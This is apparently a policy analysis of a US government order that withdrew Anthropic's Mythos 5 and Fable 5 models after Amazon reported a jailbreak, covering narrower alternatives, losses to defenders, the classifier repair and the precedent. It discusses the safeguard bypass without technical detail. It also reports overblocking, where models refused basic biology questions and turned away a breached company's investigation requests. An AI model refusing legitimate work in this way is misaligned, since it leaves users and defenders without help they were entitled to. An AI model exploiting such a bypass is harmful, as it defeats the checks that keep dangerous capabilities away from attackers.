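Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies. Testers can find narrow jailbreaks in every leading model, so a rule requiring withdrawal after any jailbreak would have that effect. But an official told Axios that the concern applied only to models at Mythos' level or above, and that no other model on the market had reached that level. A rule limited to those models would therefore have stopped only Anthropic in June. It would have affected more companies as they caught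 up, and by September OpenAI had rated its Astra model critical for hacking.

Because the order singled out one company, some also suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes Warner asking whether objective security concerns were the real reason for the order. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which is some evidence that it was worried about powerful models in general. But OpenAI received a request before launch rather than an order after it, as Anthropic had.

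### Narrower measures

The government could have left Mythos 5 alone. The bypassed safeguards were meant to keep the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, which the vetted partners already had permission to use. If officials distrusted some partners, they could have restricted only those.

Anthropic could have temporarily sent all of Fable 5's security requests, and any doubtful coding requests, to the weaker Opus 4.8. This would have annoyed programmers but kept the model available for other work. Anthropic already had the classifiers and the fallback, and the eventual repair was a more precise version of the same measure. It is not publicly known whether the company could have widened the block that Friday, or whether anyone discussed doing so.

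A ban limited to China, Russia and similar countries would have fitted the regulation better but achieved little, because Anthropic already barred access from China and determined users can disguise their location.

Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that a complete shutdown may have been what the administration wanted. If he is right, the form of the order is troubling, because a ban on foreigners that predictably stopped everyone would have let officials withdraw a product without having to justify withdrawing it from Americans.

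### What users and defenders lost

Fable 5 was unavailable for more than eighteen days. It had been on the market for only three days before that, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and Opus 4.8 could do much of the same work. Nolan reports that a British MP said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Nobody appears to have measured how the interruption affected them.

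The loss to network defenders was probably more serious. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders, while attackers could get similar help from other models. Moussouris says her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their signatures are better evidence of what defenders lost than of what the bypass could do.

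Mozilla's Firefox team used Mythos Preview, the earlier restricted model, to find 271 flaws, which it then fixed. If Mythos 5 was at least as useful, two weeks without it could have left many flaws undiscovered, though there is no way to know how many of them attackers would have found first.

Many maintainers of widely used free software are not American citizens. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from people working in AI and security, argues that cutting them off makes software less safe everywhere, including in the United States.

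The order also damaged confidence in American suppliers. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the order sat awkwardly with a presidential memorandum issued a week earlier, which demanded that no company be able to cut off AI systems that American national security depends on. The government had now made Anthropic cut off allied countries' access to its AI systems.

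### The repair and the return

On 26 June, two weeks after the withdrawal, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 remained restricted. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic.

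Beginning with vetted users was sensible, but it suggests the government could have exempted them from the start. The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still provide information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Even a small gap matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gave no figure for variations on it.

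The repair probably did little to keep information from attackers, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. The repair is more valuable if Amazon's technique could have drawn out abilities that only Fable 5 had, but the public evidence does not show whether it could.

The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests from honest users more often, but Anthropic did not publish how many. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that Fable 5 had become more restrictive with code and refused basic biology questions, though these complaints don't show how common the problem was.

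Overblocking can also weaken defence. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration that when OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, the breached company had to investigate with a Chinese model because the leading American ones refused too many of its requests (U.S. Senate, 2026).

The return to service met some of the conditions that a careful company would set. Anthropic published an account of the bypass and the repair, and CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Their opinion deserves some weight because CAISI belongs to the department that had ordered the suspension. It also makes the suspension harder to understand, since it covers the safeguards in place on 12 June.

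The department explained much less. Lutnick said it had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models and had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Without that explanation, another company can't tell what it would have to do to get restrictions on its own model lifted.

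### What Anthropic agreed to

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The second condition is so broad that Anthropic could lose its models again even if it kept all its commitments.

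Anthropic's own announcement was more specific. For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised to:

- give the government early access to both the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help with testing
- notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing
- provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research
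- work with other companies on a shared, voluntary standard

It also began drafting its severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. An agreed scale and a staffed reporting channel might have prevented much of the confusion on 12 June, when Anthropic and the government argued about severity without a common measure.

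Anthropic accepted government control in principle. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. In its statement on the shutdown, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the order met none of those conditions. Its position was reasonable, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in demanding more procedure after the order shut down its product.

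### The precedent

The case showed that the government can remove a leading AI model from the market within hours, without publishing its evidence or going to court first. It did not settle whether this is legal, and companies may not want to test that in court, because a lawsuit takes far longer than a company can comfortably go without its main product. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a long dispute with the government especially unattractive.

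Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process in the June executive order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both call the process licensing in practice, although the two think tanks are usually on opposite sides politically.

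In August, the senators asked the administration to state its criteria, give companies notice and a chance to answer the evidence, and provide an appeal. They also wanted it to distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and to treat developers with comparable models alike. The think tank CNAS (2026) proposes a standing process in which the government collects jailbreak reports in one place, assesses their severity and responds accordingly. With such a process, officials could have compared Amazon's findings with what other models could do before they sent the letter, a comparison that Anthropic made afterwards.

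The precedent also affects what companies will tell the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with officials about their own models. They might also become more willing to report flaws in a rival's model, because a report could now remove it from the market. There is no public evidence that Amazon acted for that reason, and as a major investor in Anthropic it stood to lose from the shutdown. But officials who receive such reports will need to check both the finding and the interests of the company that sent it.
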